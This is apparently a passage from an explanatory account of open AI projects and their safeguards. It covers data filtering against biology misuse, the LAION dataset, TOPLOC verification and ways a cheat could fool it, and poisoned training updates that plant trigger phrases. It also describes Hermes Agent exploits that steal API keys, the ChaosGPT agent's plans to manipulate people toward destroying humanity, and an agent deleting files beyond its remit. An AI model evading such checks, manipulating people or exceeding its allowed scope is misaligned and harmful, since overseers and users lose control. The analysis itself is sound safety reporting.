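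Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. He had contacted the company beforehand, but its tool for restricting access to a model was not ready. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the company had decided, after much internal debate, to keep the model available. The documentation had to warn people clearly about the model, and visitors could not try it on the page itself. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model about hateful parts of the web, some of which were already in other models' training data.

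Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, had already pointed out in the same discussion that medicine had a better way to share risky material. Researchers who want certain hospital records must register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Hugging Face moved in that direction, and by 7 June its engineers had rushed out a first version of the access controls, according to a post by Delangue that Fortune (2022) reproduced. The company disabled access altogether soon afterwards, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

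Kilcher asked his critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that someone could not have done with GPT-J. The main documented harm seems to be the posts themselves, which went to a board already full of similar material. But The Gradient argued persuasively that Kilcher, who had spent about three months on the project, saved anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot much of that work by publishing the finished model. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning what he had done.

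The episode counts against EleutherAI's argument about bad actors, because Kilcher was neither rich nor backed by a laboratory. The expensive part of the work had already been done in training GPT-J, and the model's licence placed no conditions on what he did with it. But nothing close to a catastrophe happened, as EleutherAI had correctly expected of a model this size.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous facts out of the training data

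EleutherAI promised that open models would help safety research, and its collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute produced a substantial result in 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make an open-weight model safer by controlling its training data. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain how to make one, even without the refusals. The approach makes sense because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

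The team searched more than 400 million documents for text about dangerous biology. The first stage of its filter checked each document against a list of about 6,000 suspicious terms and let through any that contained fewer than two, which cleared about 92% of the collection. In the second stage, a small language model sorted the remaining documents into worrying ones and ordinary biology. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

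The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the text and others on filtered versions. In the most successful recipe, the team removed every document flagged by the word list, without further review, for the first 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It used both stages of the filter only for the last 50 billion tokens.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of exam questions on harmless topics close to bioweapons, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but they about matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. This is a much better tradeoff than Mehrabi and colleagues got when they deleted prejudiced statements from ConceptNet, after which the retrained model produced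 fewer valid facts.

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to undo their safeguard. They fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the kind of scientific papers that the exam questions came from. The models' scores rose but, according to EleutherAI's summary, stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. One of these, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing when a dangerous subject comes up. It wore off even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not undo the effect of filtering.

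Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps costs about $50, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). In the original paper, four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, so one full run needs roughly 10 chip-hours at $5 each. Complete recovery might cost more, since the original runs had not quite closed the gap, but O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that a few thousand extra steps would add very little.

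They think finding the right documents would be the harder part for an attacker. The exam and its accompanying collection of papers cost over $200,000 to develop. That figure probably overstates the difficulty, because it includes the cost of writing the questions, which an attacker would not need. But the papers are also fairly harmless, and instructions for building an actual weapon would be much harder to get.

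The filter may therefore give less protection when the missing information is easy to find elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filter on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and the models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Those sequences came from a public database, so an attacker could easily get them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned that attackers might recover dangerous abilities from filtered biology models by fine-tuning them.

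The filter also doesn't stop a model from using facts that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models, which scored close to chance without the summaries, did nearly as well as the unfiltered one with them. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers itself. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method did alone. However, every combination failed when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

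Filtering also does not seem to make a model less toxic. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on inclinations, because a model can only learn a laboratory technique from the few documents that describe it but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. If so, a better filter on the Pile would not have prevented GPT-4chan, and in any case Kilcher trained that model on hateful text he supplied himself.

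EleutherAI released the filtered models, the unfiltered model and the code, but this time it withheld the documents that the filter had removed, which would have given an attacker a ready-made collection for putting the knowledge back. EleutherAI is now a nonprofit with 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and safeguards for open-weight models are one of its main subjects.

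### BigScience and a licence with forbidden uses

BigScience was more organised than EleutherAI from the start. It grew out of a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and a partnership between Hugging Face and French language researchers. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that over 1,200 people eventually registered. They split into working groups for tasks such as choosing data, designing the model and keeping the training run going. Phang and colleagues point out that discussions took place on an invitation-only chat server, so BigScience had some control over who took part.

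In 2022 the workshop released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 and about 29 times as many as GPT-J. It could write in dozens of languages. *BigScience* (2022) explains that participants deliberately chose which languages to include, partly to make themselves more aware of the people whose words they were using. This differed from scraping whatever the web contained, but it was mainly a way to be fair to speakers of different languages, and a model that can write in more languages can also write propaganda in more of them.

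BigScience's participants wrote an ethical charter and researched the relevant laws in several countries. The charter's main values were inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. These values helped the working groups make choices, but openness conflicts with responsibility whenever a model might be dangerous. BigScience dealt with this conflict mostly through BLOOM's licence, which let anyone download the model but prohibited particular uses.

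BigScience's Responsible AI Licence forbids people to use BLOOM to harass others, give medical advice, or spread false information in order to hurt someone. It also forbids them to publish BLOOM's text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions. The disclosure rule would have covered Kilcher's bots if he had built them with BLOOM.

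It is much less clear that the ban would have stopped him. To enforce a licence, somebody must notice the violation, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer and its output carries no label. They must then identify the user, show that the text came from BLOOM, and pay for a lawsuit, perhaps in another country. A research workshop is badly placed to do any of this, so an anonymous harasser has little reason to fear legal action from it. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights.

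Such a licence has more influence on people who can be found and have something to lose. A hospital's lawyers would probably stop it from using BLOOM to advise patients, and Kilcher, who put his name to his work, might have hesitated. A hosting company can also cite the licence when it removes a model. But Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan without such a clause, so the licence would mainly have given it a clearer justification.

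The restrictions also have drawbacks. BLOOM is not strictly open source, because open-source licences, as usually defined, cannot forbid particular uses. An ARC Prize entrant who included it would probably break the contest's rules. The blanket ban on medical advice applies to careful doctors in countries with few hospitals as well as to fraudsters selling fake cures.

### LAION and five billion links

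LAION is a German nonprofit that builds open datasets. Its largest has caused more serious trouble than anything EleutherAI or BigScience released. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes this dataset, which contains 5.85 billion images with matching text that researchers could use to train programs that recognise or generate pictures. According to the *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset*, the closest public collection before it had 100 million images and videos, while Google had used a dataset of 6.6 billion image-text pairs. LAION wanted people outside a few rich institutions to be able to do this research.

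LAION's software went through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and collected links to images along with the descriptions that websites attach to them. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that estimates how well a description fits an image, and kept the pairs that fitted. A photograph of a dog labelled "dog on a beach" would probably pass, while the same photograph labelled "IMG_2041" would not. An illegal image with an accurate description would also pass. Volunteers could not have looked at every image, since one person viewing one per second without sleep would need about 185 years.

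LAION therefore ran other filters to find illegal content, and published a score for each image estimating how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable, so that users could remove such images. Its leaders knew that the filters were imperfect. 404 Media found that as early as 2021 they had discussed on Discord the possibility that the data included child abuse images. In a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, says that LAION had tried to remove links to such images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

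In December 2023, David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* confirmed that LAION's dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His findings included hundreds of images that child protection organisations already knew about, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION gives the total as 1,008 working links to images that were abuse material or likely to be. That is about one link in 5.8 million, but people had already used the dataset to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

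LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day the report appeared. LAION (2023) said that it had published only links, not images, and had developed "rigorous filters" of its own. It later complained that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg only a day in advance, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally warn the people responsible first so that they can fix a problem before it becomes public.

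### Why LAION's filters failed

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. According to the account published with it (LAION, 2024), LAION's own software had scored the great majority of the abuse images above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 for being unsafe. But LAION had kept most sexual images in the dataset and left users to decide what to do about them. The score also could not distinguish legal pornography from illegal abuse images.

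LAION had not compared its dataset with lists of known abuse images. Child protection organisations keep these lists as hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Identical files have identical hashes, so a computer can recognise a known image without anyone opening it. In 2024 LAION compared its dataset with about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel. It found 18 matches with the Foundation's hashes, 1,129 with the Canadian Centre's and 1,714 with Thiel's. After accounting for overlap, these came to 2,236 different links.

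In March 2023, LAION hashed the images in the dataset to stop people from secretly replacing the pictures behind the links. If it had also had the organisations' lists, it could have used these hashes to find many of the abuse images nine months before Thiel's report.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because some of the links no longer worked and it did not open any of them to check. It also says the number refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links, which is too strong. The lists cover only images that someone has already found and reported. Even a known image could escape detection, because the kind of hash LAION mostly used changes if anyone resizes or re-saves a picture. The figure is an upper bound only on the matches that led to abuse images, and the dataset could have contained others that nobody had identified.

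When LAION published a clean version, it removed tens of millions of other links along with the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, so that no one could identify those images by comparing the old and new versions. It chose the additional links for their high unsafe scores and suspicious words in their descriptions. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. A stricter version leaves out most other sexual images. To download either version, people must now give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

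LAION asked people to delete old copies of the dataset or switch to the new version, but it could not make them do so. The models were even harder to fix, because deleting a link does not change a model that has already learned from the image. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. Eight months later the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

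LAION argues, correctly, that the affair also shows the value of openness, since Thiel could examine the dataset only because it was public. Outsiders cannot run the same check on a company's private training data, so LAION's bad record does not prove that its data was worse than Google's or OpenAI's. But outsiders took more than a year to find the problem, and during that time anyone could copy the links because the dataset was public.

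### Data, licence and release compared

Volunteers can control the risk when they choose the data, when they write the licence, and when they decide whether to release the result and to whom. How much each choice helps depends on what might go wrong.

| | Filtering the data | Restricting uses in the licence | Limiting the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech bots | Little help, since the user can supply hateful text | May deter people who use their own names | Could restrict the model to approved researchers |
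| Help with bioweapons | Useful against people who lack the right documents | Almost none, since a terrorist will ignore it | Works while the weights stay private, but also blocks useful research |
| Links to abuse images | Hash lists can remove known images | Almost none, since the images are already illegal | Leaves fewer copies to track down |

Filtering is the only one of these measures that still works on a copy the developers have lost track of. A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts even if a criminal downloads it from an obscure website, whereas a licence would have to be enforced and a decision to limit the release would already have failed. But developers must know in advance what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues could list worrying topics in biology, but in 2021 EleutherAI could hardly have made such a list for every way that people might misuse GPT-J.

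Limiting a release requires less foresight, and developers can relax the limits later. They could give a new model to a few dozen researchers for a month, see what they manage to do with it, and then decide whether to publish. EleutherAI would object that well-funded groups will build their own version in the meantime. That may be true, but a month's delay would have done EleutherAI little harm, since two of its first models had sat forgotten on a hard drive for longer than that.

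Delay would have been especially useful for LAION, because a known method could largely solve its problem. In 2024, comparing the dataset with the lists of known abuse images took about two months, from late February to late April. If LAION had obtained those lists and done the same work before the first release in 2022, the dataset would probably never have included most of the links that Thiel found.

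## Prime Intellect and Nous Research: training models on strangers' computers

EleutherAI could train large models because Google and CoreWeave lent it hardware. The companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research want to train models without such patrons by combining computers that belong to many people. Prime Intellect (2024) promised that anyone would be able to contribute computing power, money and code to open models and share in owning them. The last step of its announced plan was "aligned AGI that benefits all of humanity".

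Using strangers' computers makes vetting harder. Reviewers can read a volunteer's fact or line of code, but a computer helping to train a model sends back billions of numbers or thousands of pages of generated text. The computer's owner might send junk to collect a payment, or send work that secretly teaches the model something harmful.

### How scattered computers train one model

Training changes a model's weights slightly after each batch of text. In a data centre, the chips exchange results after every batch, over connections up to a thousand times faster than those between distant sites. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training over the slower connections with DiLoCo, a DeepMind method that needs far fewer exchanges.

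Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a while on different text. It then works out how far its weights have moved, and the group averages the changes from all k participants:

average change = (change 1 + change 2 + … + change k) ÷ k

The group uses this average to update the shared model, and everyone resumes training from the new weights. INTELLECT-1 participants trained alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges, which typically took under two minutes within the United States and about eight minutes worldwide.

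A plain average lets one participant outweigh all the others. Suppose 13 honest participants want to raise a weight by 1, and a fourteenth reports a change of −27. The average is (13 − 27) ÷ 14, or −1, so the weight falls by 1. Sabotage this crude would probably wreck the model, and somebody would notice. A patient saboteur might make small changes that cause bad behaviour only when a user types a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal that behaviour.

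### INTELLECT-1: approved participants

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters. Thirty providers of computing power, including Hugging Face and some people known only by their usernames, helped train it over 42 days in late 2024. At most 14 machines, each with eight high-end chips, worked at the same time.

Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute through the company's platform. The run seems to have been less open in practice. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a later project, lists INTELLECT-1 among the runs that used only approved participants.

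The software removed any machine that sent no signal for six seconds, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model when four of 12 machines dropped out at once. These measures deal with breakdowns, but Jaghouar and colleagues describe no test for a participant who stays online and sends poisoned changes to the model. The main protection was therefore knowing who had joined, which is reasonable with 30 providers but would not work with thousands of strangers.

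The model was also fairly weak. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, while Meta's older LLaMA 2 scored 54.8% with 13 billion parameters and twice as much training text.

### INTELLECT-2: open to anyone

In 2025 Prime Intellect stopped requiring approval to take part. A machine with four consumer graphics cards was enough, according to the company's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*. In the paper *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) thank 18 contributors by name or username, at least two of them company staff.

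Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. The model attempted maths and programming problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then made answers like the correct ones more likely.

Outsiders' computers only generated and graded the answers, while trusted computers changed the weights. Outsiders did most of the computing, since generating answers took about 4.5 times as much as learning from them. This division removes the danger in the averaging example, because outsiders cannot send in changes to the weights. But they could still send false answers, perhaps by running a model that needs less computing and claiming it was the right one.

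The contributors also took a risk, because their machines ran programs the model had written. Jaghouar and colleagues used a sandbox, which they considered sufficient for simple programming puzzles, but said harder tasks would need stronger isolation.

### How TOPLOC checks the work

Prime Intellect's TOPLOC check tests whether a particular model processed a particular text. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, produces different numbers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest of these numbers as a fingerprint, because rounding differences between graphics chips mostly affect the small ones.

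In INTELLECT-2 the check worked as follows:

1. The contributor's machine downloads the latest weights and confirms that its copy is exact. A formula based on the machine's address and the current training step determines which problems it gets, so its owner cannot choose easy ones.
2. The machine generates answers. At intervals of 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state, along with their positions, and packs them into a code of 258 bytes. Storing the full hidden states would take about a thousand times as much space.
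3. The machine uploads the answers, their marks and the codes.
4. A trusted computer, the validator, runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time, so checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than writing it.
5. The validator compares its own 128 numbers with the contributor's. Computers store each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.
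6. If the work fails, the system discards it, penalises the contributor and removes the machine from the run.

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cheats in their tests. At most 28 exponents differed when they ran the same model honestly on different chips and software. At least 67 differed when they secretly told a model to praise tacos in every answer, and at least 125 differed when they substituted another model.

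The wide gap between 28 and 67 makes the method look sound, but the perfect score is partly a result of the researchers choosing their thresholds after analysing errors from these same experiments. They also tested only a fixed set of changes, and a real cheat would look for one they had not tried.

### What the check can miss

Ong and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in TOPLOC. It has trouble detecting slight retraining of a model or very small changes to the instructions. It also does not verify who wrote the text. A cheat could have a small model write the answers, run them through the correct model afterwards, and submit a valid fingerprint. The same trick would presumably work with text a saboteur wrote by hand.

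For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for this. The validator looks at the probability the correct model assigns to each token in the answer. If another model generated the text, unusually many tokens will have probabilities close to zero.

The marks may have been easier to fake than the answers. Contributors' machines marked the answers, and the validators checked that each mark was within the permitted range. Jaghouar and colleagues do not mention re-marking the answers, so a contributor who reported a 1 for a wrong answer could apparently have passed validation.

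To save time, the validators also checked only a random sample of the work. If they checked one batch in ten, someone who faked 50 batches for money would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, but a saboteur who needed only five bad batches would have a 59% chance. Random checks and penalties work best against people who cheat for pay, because they have to cheat often and have something to lose.

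### INTELLECT-3 and the open runs of 2026

Prime Intellect trained its next model for two months on a single cluster of 512 chips, rather than on outsiders' machines (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). The model has 106 billion parameters and started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Outsiders could instead contribute environments, which are sets of tasks with programs that score a model's attempts. Prime Intellect runs an open registry for them, although the company itself built many of the environments it used for INTELLECT-3. Environments need different vetting from graphics cards, because a badly designed scoring program can reward the wrong behaviour even if every computer runs it correctly.

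Other groups continued to train models on scattered machines. Nous Research used approved participants on its Psyche network to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which anyone could help train, used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. Its developers found it broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, including LLaMA 2 70B. That was a large advance for open participation, but LLaMA 2 was nearly three years old by then.

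| Model | Parameters | Who could lend computers | What the lent computers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | Trained the whole model |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Anyone | Generated and marked answers |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | Nobody | Nothing |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Trained the model |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone | Trained the model |
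| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Anyone | Trained one part each |

Pluralis-8B is the smallest of these models but has the most unusual design. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it over 40 days. Each participant held only one part of the model, and nobody ever had all the weights.

This comes closer than OpenCog Hyperon to Goertzel's idea of a network that a thief cannot copy, provided that nobody can join under many names and collect all the parts. It would also make a dangerous model harder to leak. But no participant could test the complete model alone, so the group would have to agree to test it together.

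Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, saw INTELLECT-2 as a problem for regulation. Much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can gather the computing power to train a powerful model, and loose federations of computer owners could make that untrue. INTELLECT-3 returned to a single cluster, which suggests that a data centre was still the easier choice in 2025, but Covenant-72B shows that a federation with open membership can at least train a large model.

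### Honest work and safe models

TOPLOC can show that a contributor ran the right model on the right problem, but not that the resulting model is safe. If the organisers decided to train a model to design nerve agents, and every contributor did the work faithfully, all of it would pass TOPLOC's checks.

INTELLECT-2 is a mild example of a model getting worse at something without any contributor cheating. Its score on one maths test rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues think the drop probably happened because they trained it only on maths and programming.

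Safety therefore depends on whoever chooses the data and rewards and decides whether to release the model. For INTELLECT-2, this was Prime Intellect. It could have filtered the training data, as EleutherAI later did for dangerous biology, or tested whether the model would help with a crime. Its published results cover only maths, programming, science questions and following instructions. The omission probably did little harm, because the model was only slightly better than one that anybody could already download.

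The closest Prime Intellect comes to a reply is to argue that concentrated power is the greater danger. In its launch post for INTELLECT-1, the company called open-source AI "the key to countering the risks of centralization". In the technical report, Jaghouar and colleagues argue that if a few companies and governments control advanced AI, someone is more likely to seize or misuse it. This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but sharing ownership of a model among thousands of people doesn't prevent one of them from using it to help make a weapon.

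The same report notes that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts of computing in 12 years, and suggests that community training could one day exceed any central facility. If it does, safety testing will matter much more than it did for INTELLECT-2. It may also be harder to organise. Jaghouar and colleagues regard INTELLECT-2's central coordinator as a limitation and plan to replace it with a peer-to-peer network, but a central coordinator can also stop a run that is going wrong.

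### Nous Research and models that rarely refuse

Nous Research is best known for Hermes, a series of open models meant to refuse as few requests as possible. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company measures this. Its staff wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply was a refusal. A model earns points for answering, except in three categories where it earns points for refusing, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

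| Model | Score on Nous's refusal test |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Hermes 4 with reasoning had the highest score of the 14 entries, which Nous presents as a success. Needless refusals are a problem, for example when a nurse asks what dose of a drug is fatal, but Hermes would earn the same credit for answering a poisoner. The combined score also doesn't show how often a model refused in the three categories where Nous wanted it to.

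Nous doesn't seem to have published a test, before or after release, of whether Hermes 4 could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. It also doesn't seem to have responded directly to the concern that honest training can produce an unsafe model. The closest it comes is the three exceptions in its refusal test, which show that Nous does not want its models to answer everything.

In Nous's defence, people can train the refusals out of any open-weight model, but one that already rarely refuses, like GPT-4chan, saves them the work.

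### Hermes Agent

Nous also makes Hermes Agent, an agent framework that accepts requests through messaging apps and can install skills published by other people. Weak security is more serious here than in a chatbot because an attacker who takes control of the agent can run commands and edit files.

Researchers found many flaws in Hermes Agent during 2026. An early count, Radical Notion's *NousResearch hermes-agent Vulnerabilities*, lists 19 CVEs (numbered public records of software flaws), all with publicly available working attack methods. stack.watch's *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent* later counted 41 for the year, with an average severity of 6.1 out of 10. Such averages are rough, since a flaw's score can differ between versions of the standard scale. *CVE-2026-9366* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates a single flaw 7.3 on one version and 5.5 on a newer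 one.

One of the worst flaws, which vuln.today's *Nousresearch* dates to September, let an attacker run a command hidden in the settings of a folder of code. If someone opened the folder in Hermes Agent and sent any message, the agent checked the folder's status and ran the command. The attacker could then steal the keys to the user's accounts with AI companies. The developers released a fix.

Hermes Agent has a skill scanner called Skills Guard. Corgea's *hermes-agent has an Injection issue* describes a flaw in the patterns the scanner uses to recognise threats, and Adversa AI's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* reports that a malicious skill got through without any warning. Adversa AI sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming people, but its wider point is reasonable. Messages, skills and tools share the same permissions, so defenders have no single place to stop an attack.

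According to the records for the Skills Guard flaw and the 7.3-rated flaw, Nous did not respond to an early warning about either. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14625* (2026) reports the same for a flaw published in July. However, Corgea's record links to a code change in the project's repository, so the developers may have fixed the scanner without replying.

Forty-one flaws in a year may partly reflect how many people were looking for them. None of the 19 flaws Radical Notion counted was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that criminals or spies are known to have used. That is mildly reassuring, but the count dates from around June, before the September flaw became public.

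## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: the first popular open agent frameworks

Agent frameworks such as Hermes Agent first became popular in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published BabyAGI three days later. A chatbot like ChatGPT waits for a new message after every answer, but these programs wrote the next message themselves, so a language model could keep working on a goal.

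Both programs used OpenAI's models over the internet for a small fee per request. BabyAGI's first version had 105 lines of code. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* counted about 7,300 in AutoGPT a couple of weeks after its release.

### The agent loop

Nakajima got the idea from people who were using ChatGPT as a business partner and doing whatever it told them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, a podcast interview, he recalled wondering whether he could "remove the person from that equation". He modelled BabyAGI on his own working day, in which he starts at the top of a to-do list, adds tasks as they come up and occasionally reorders them. Once the user has supplied a goal and the model has written a first list, the program repeats three steps:

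1. It takes the first task on the list, asks the model to do it, and stores the result.
2. It shows the model the result and asks whether this calls for any new tasks.
3. It asks the model to put the remaining tasks in order of priority.

The developers of LangChain, an open-source tool for linking prompts together, made their own version of BabyAGI and published the output of a short run in which the goal was to write a weather report for San Francisco. The first task was "Make a todo list", and the model responded with steps such as checking the forecast and noting the temperature. In the next rounds, the program would turn steps like these into tasks and work through them. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The developers had given this version no tools, so it could not look up a forecast, and any temperature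 in its report would have been a guess.

Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima's original BabyAGI could not act on its answers. Other programmers soon added tools. AutoGPT had tools from the start. It could search the web, save files, run code, send tweets and start other agents. At each step the model wrote down its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and then chose a command. The program ran the command and returned the result to the model, which then chose the next command.

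AutoGPT often got stuck or wandered off its task. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group, told VentureBeat that its reasoning failed 15 to 30% of the time. If that is the failure rate for each step, and one bad step ruins the job, it would finish a ten-step job 3 to 20% of the time. Jim Fan, a scientist at the chip company Nvidia, called AutoGPT a fun experiment and said that people had cherry-picked most of the impressive demonstrations.

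### AutoGPT's safety measures

In its first months AutoGPT had five main safety measures:

- The program asked the user to approve each command before running it.
- Users had to turn on "continuous mode", which removed the approval step, and they could limit it to a set number of steps.
- The documentation warned that continuous mode was "potentially dangerous", and that the agent might run forever or do things its user would not have authorised.
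- Users could run the program inside Docker, which can serve as a sandbox.
- The program kept logs of its activity and errors.

Approval was the most important of these because it let a person stop a mistake before it happened. It was also tedious, and AutoGPT offered a shortcut. According to *Auto GPT*, a copy of AutoGPT's 2023 instructions, typing "y" approved one command, and typing "y" with a number approved that many in a row. Since the model generated each command after it received the result of the previous one, a user who approved 20 at once was approving 19 that had not yet been written.

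Cost also discouraged people from letting the agent run unattended. A step took up to about 30 seconds and cost between nine cents and a dollar in OpenAI fees. At that speed, an agent that ran for eight hours overnight would take 960 steps and cost between $86 and $960. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, considered accidental bills the most immediate risk from these programs.

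The developers also worried that agents could do accidental damage while carrying out users' requests. In the conference talk *The Future of Work*, Richards, Naihin and van der Leer (2023) described a report about Open Interpreter, another open-source agent. A user had asked it to delete the files of a certain type in one folder, and it deleted all such files on the laptop. Someone who read each command before approving it might have prevented this, but only if they knew enough about code to see that the command would affect files outside the folder.

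### Who checked the code

By the middle of April 2023, about 82,000 people had starred AutoGPT on GitHub, which is similar to bookmarking it. Many also sent in code, which about ten volunteers had to review. At first, the volunteers accepted almost anything that added a feature. Richards and colleagues recalled receiving thousands of proposed changes, one every two hours, with no clear way to tell which were good. An early copy of AutoGPT's instructions, *Auto-GPT*, urged people not to use the newest code because it "may often be in a broken state".

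The team responded by building a benchmark, a set of tasks to test whether the agent was improving. Success rates across several open-source agents rose from about 35% to 55% during August 2023, though the team called the results noisy. The benchmark was a sensible way to choose between hundreds of strangers' ideas, but like OpenCog's code review, it did not test whether a change made the software more dangerous.

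The volunteers also created a plug-in system, partly to reduce the number of proposals. Somebody who wanted AutoGPT to order pizza could write a separate plug-in instead of asking the maintainers to change the main program. This saved the maintainers a lot of work, but new abilities no longer had to pass their review.

BabyAGI had even less review. Nakajima accepted two outside contributions and then realised he did not understand the code people were sending him. He let community members take over and accept whatever sounded good. When he wanted to work on the program again, he found he didn't like reading other people's code, so he went back to his original version and built on that.

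AutoGPT became more orderly after a company formed around it. In 2023, Richards and colleagues announced a $12 million investment from Redpoint Ventures, and the new company hired most of the maintainers. AutoGPT's *Team structure* (2024) explains that trusted volunteers called "catalysts" could sort and screen proposals, but only maintainers could add code to the project. Hundreds of outsiders still wrote code, but most of the people who decided what to accept now worked for the company.

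### ChaosGPT

About a week after AutoGPT's release, someone told an AutoGPT agent to destroy humanity. They named it ChaosGPT, described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and gave it other goals, including world domination and immortality. They also turned on continuous mode, which let the agent act without approval, and posted a video of the run on YouTube.

ChaosGPT first planned to find the most destructive weapons available. It searched Google and found information about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent then planned to gain the power it needed to get such a weapon by manipulating people, but only by legal means. It therefore tweeted that humans were destructive and selfish and that "we must eliminate them".

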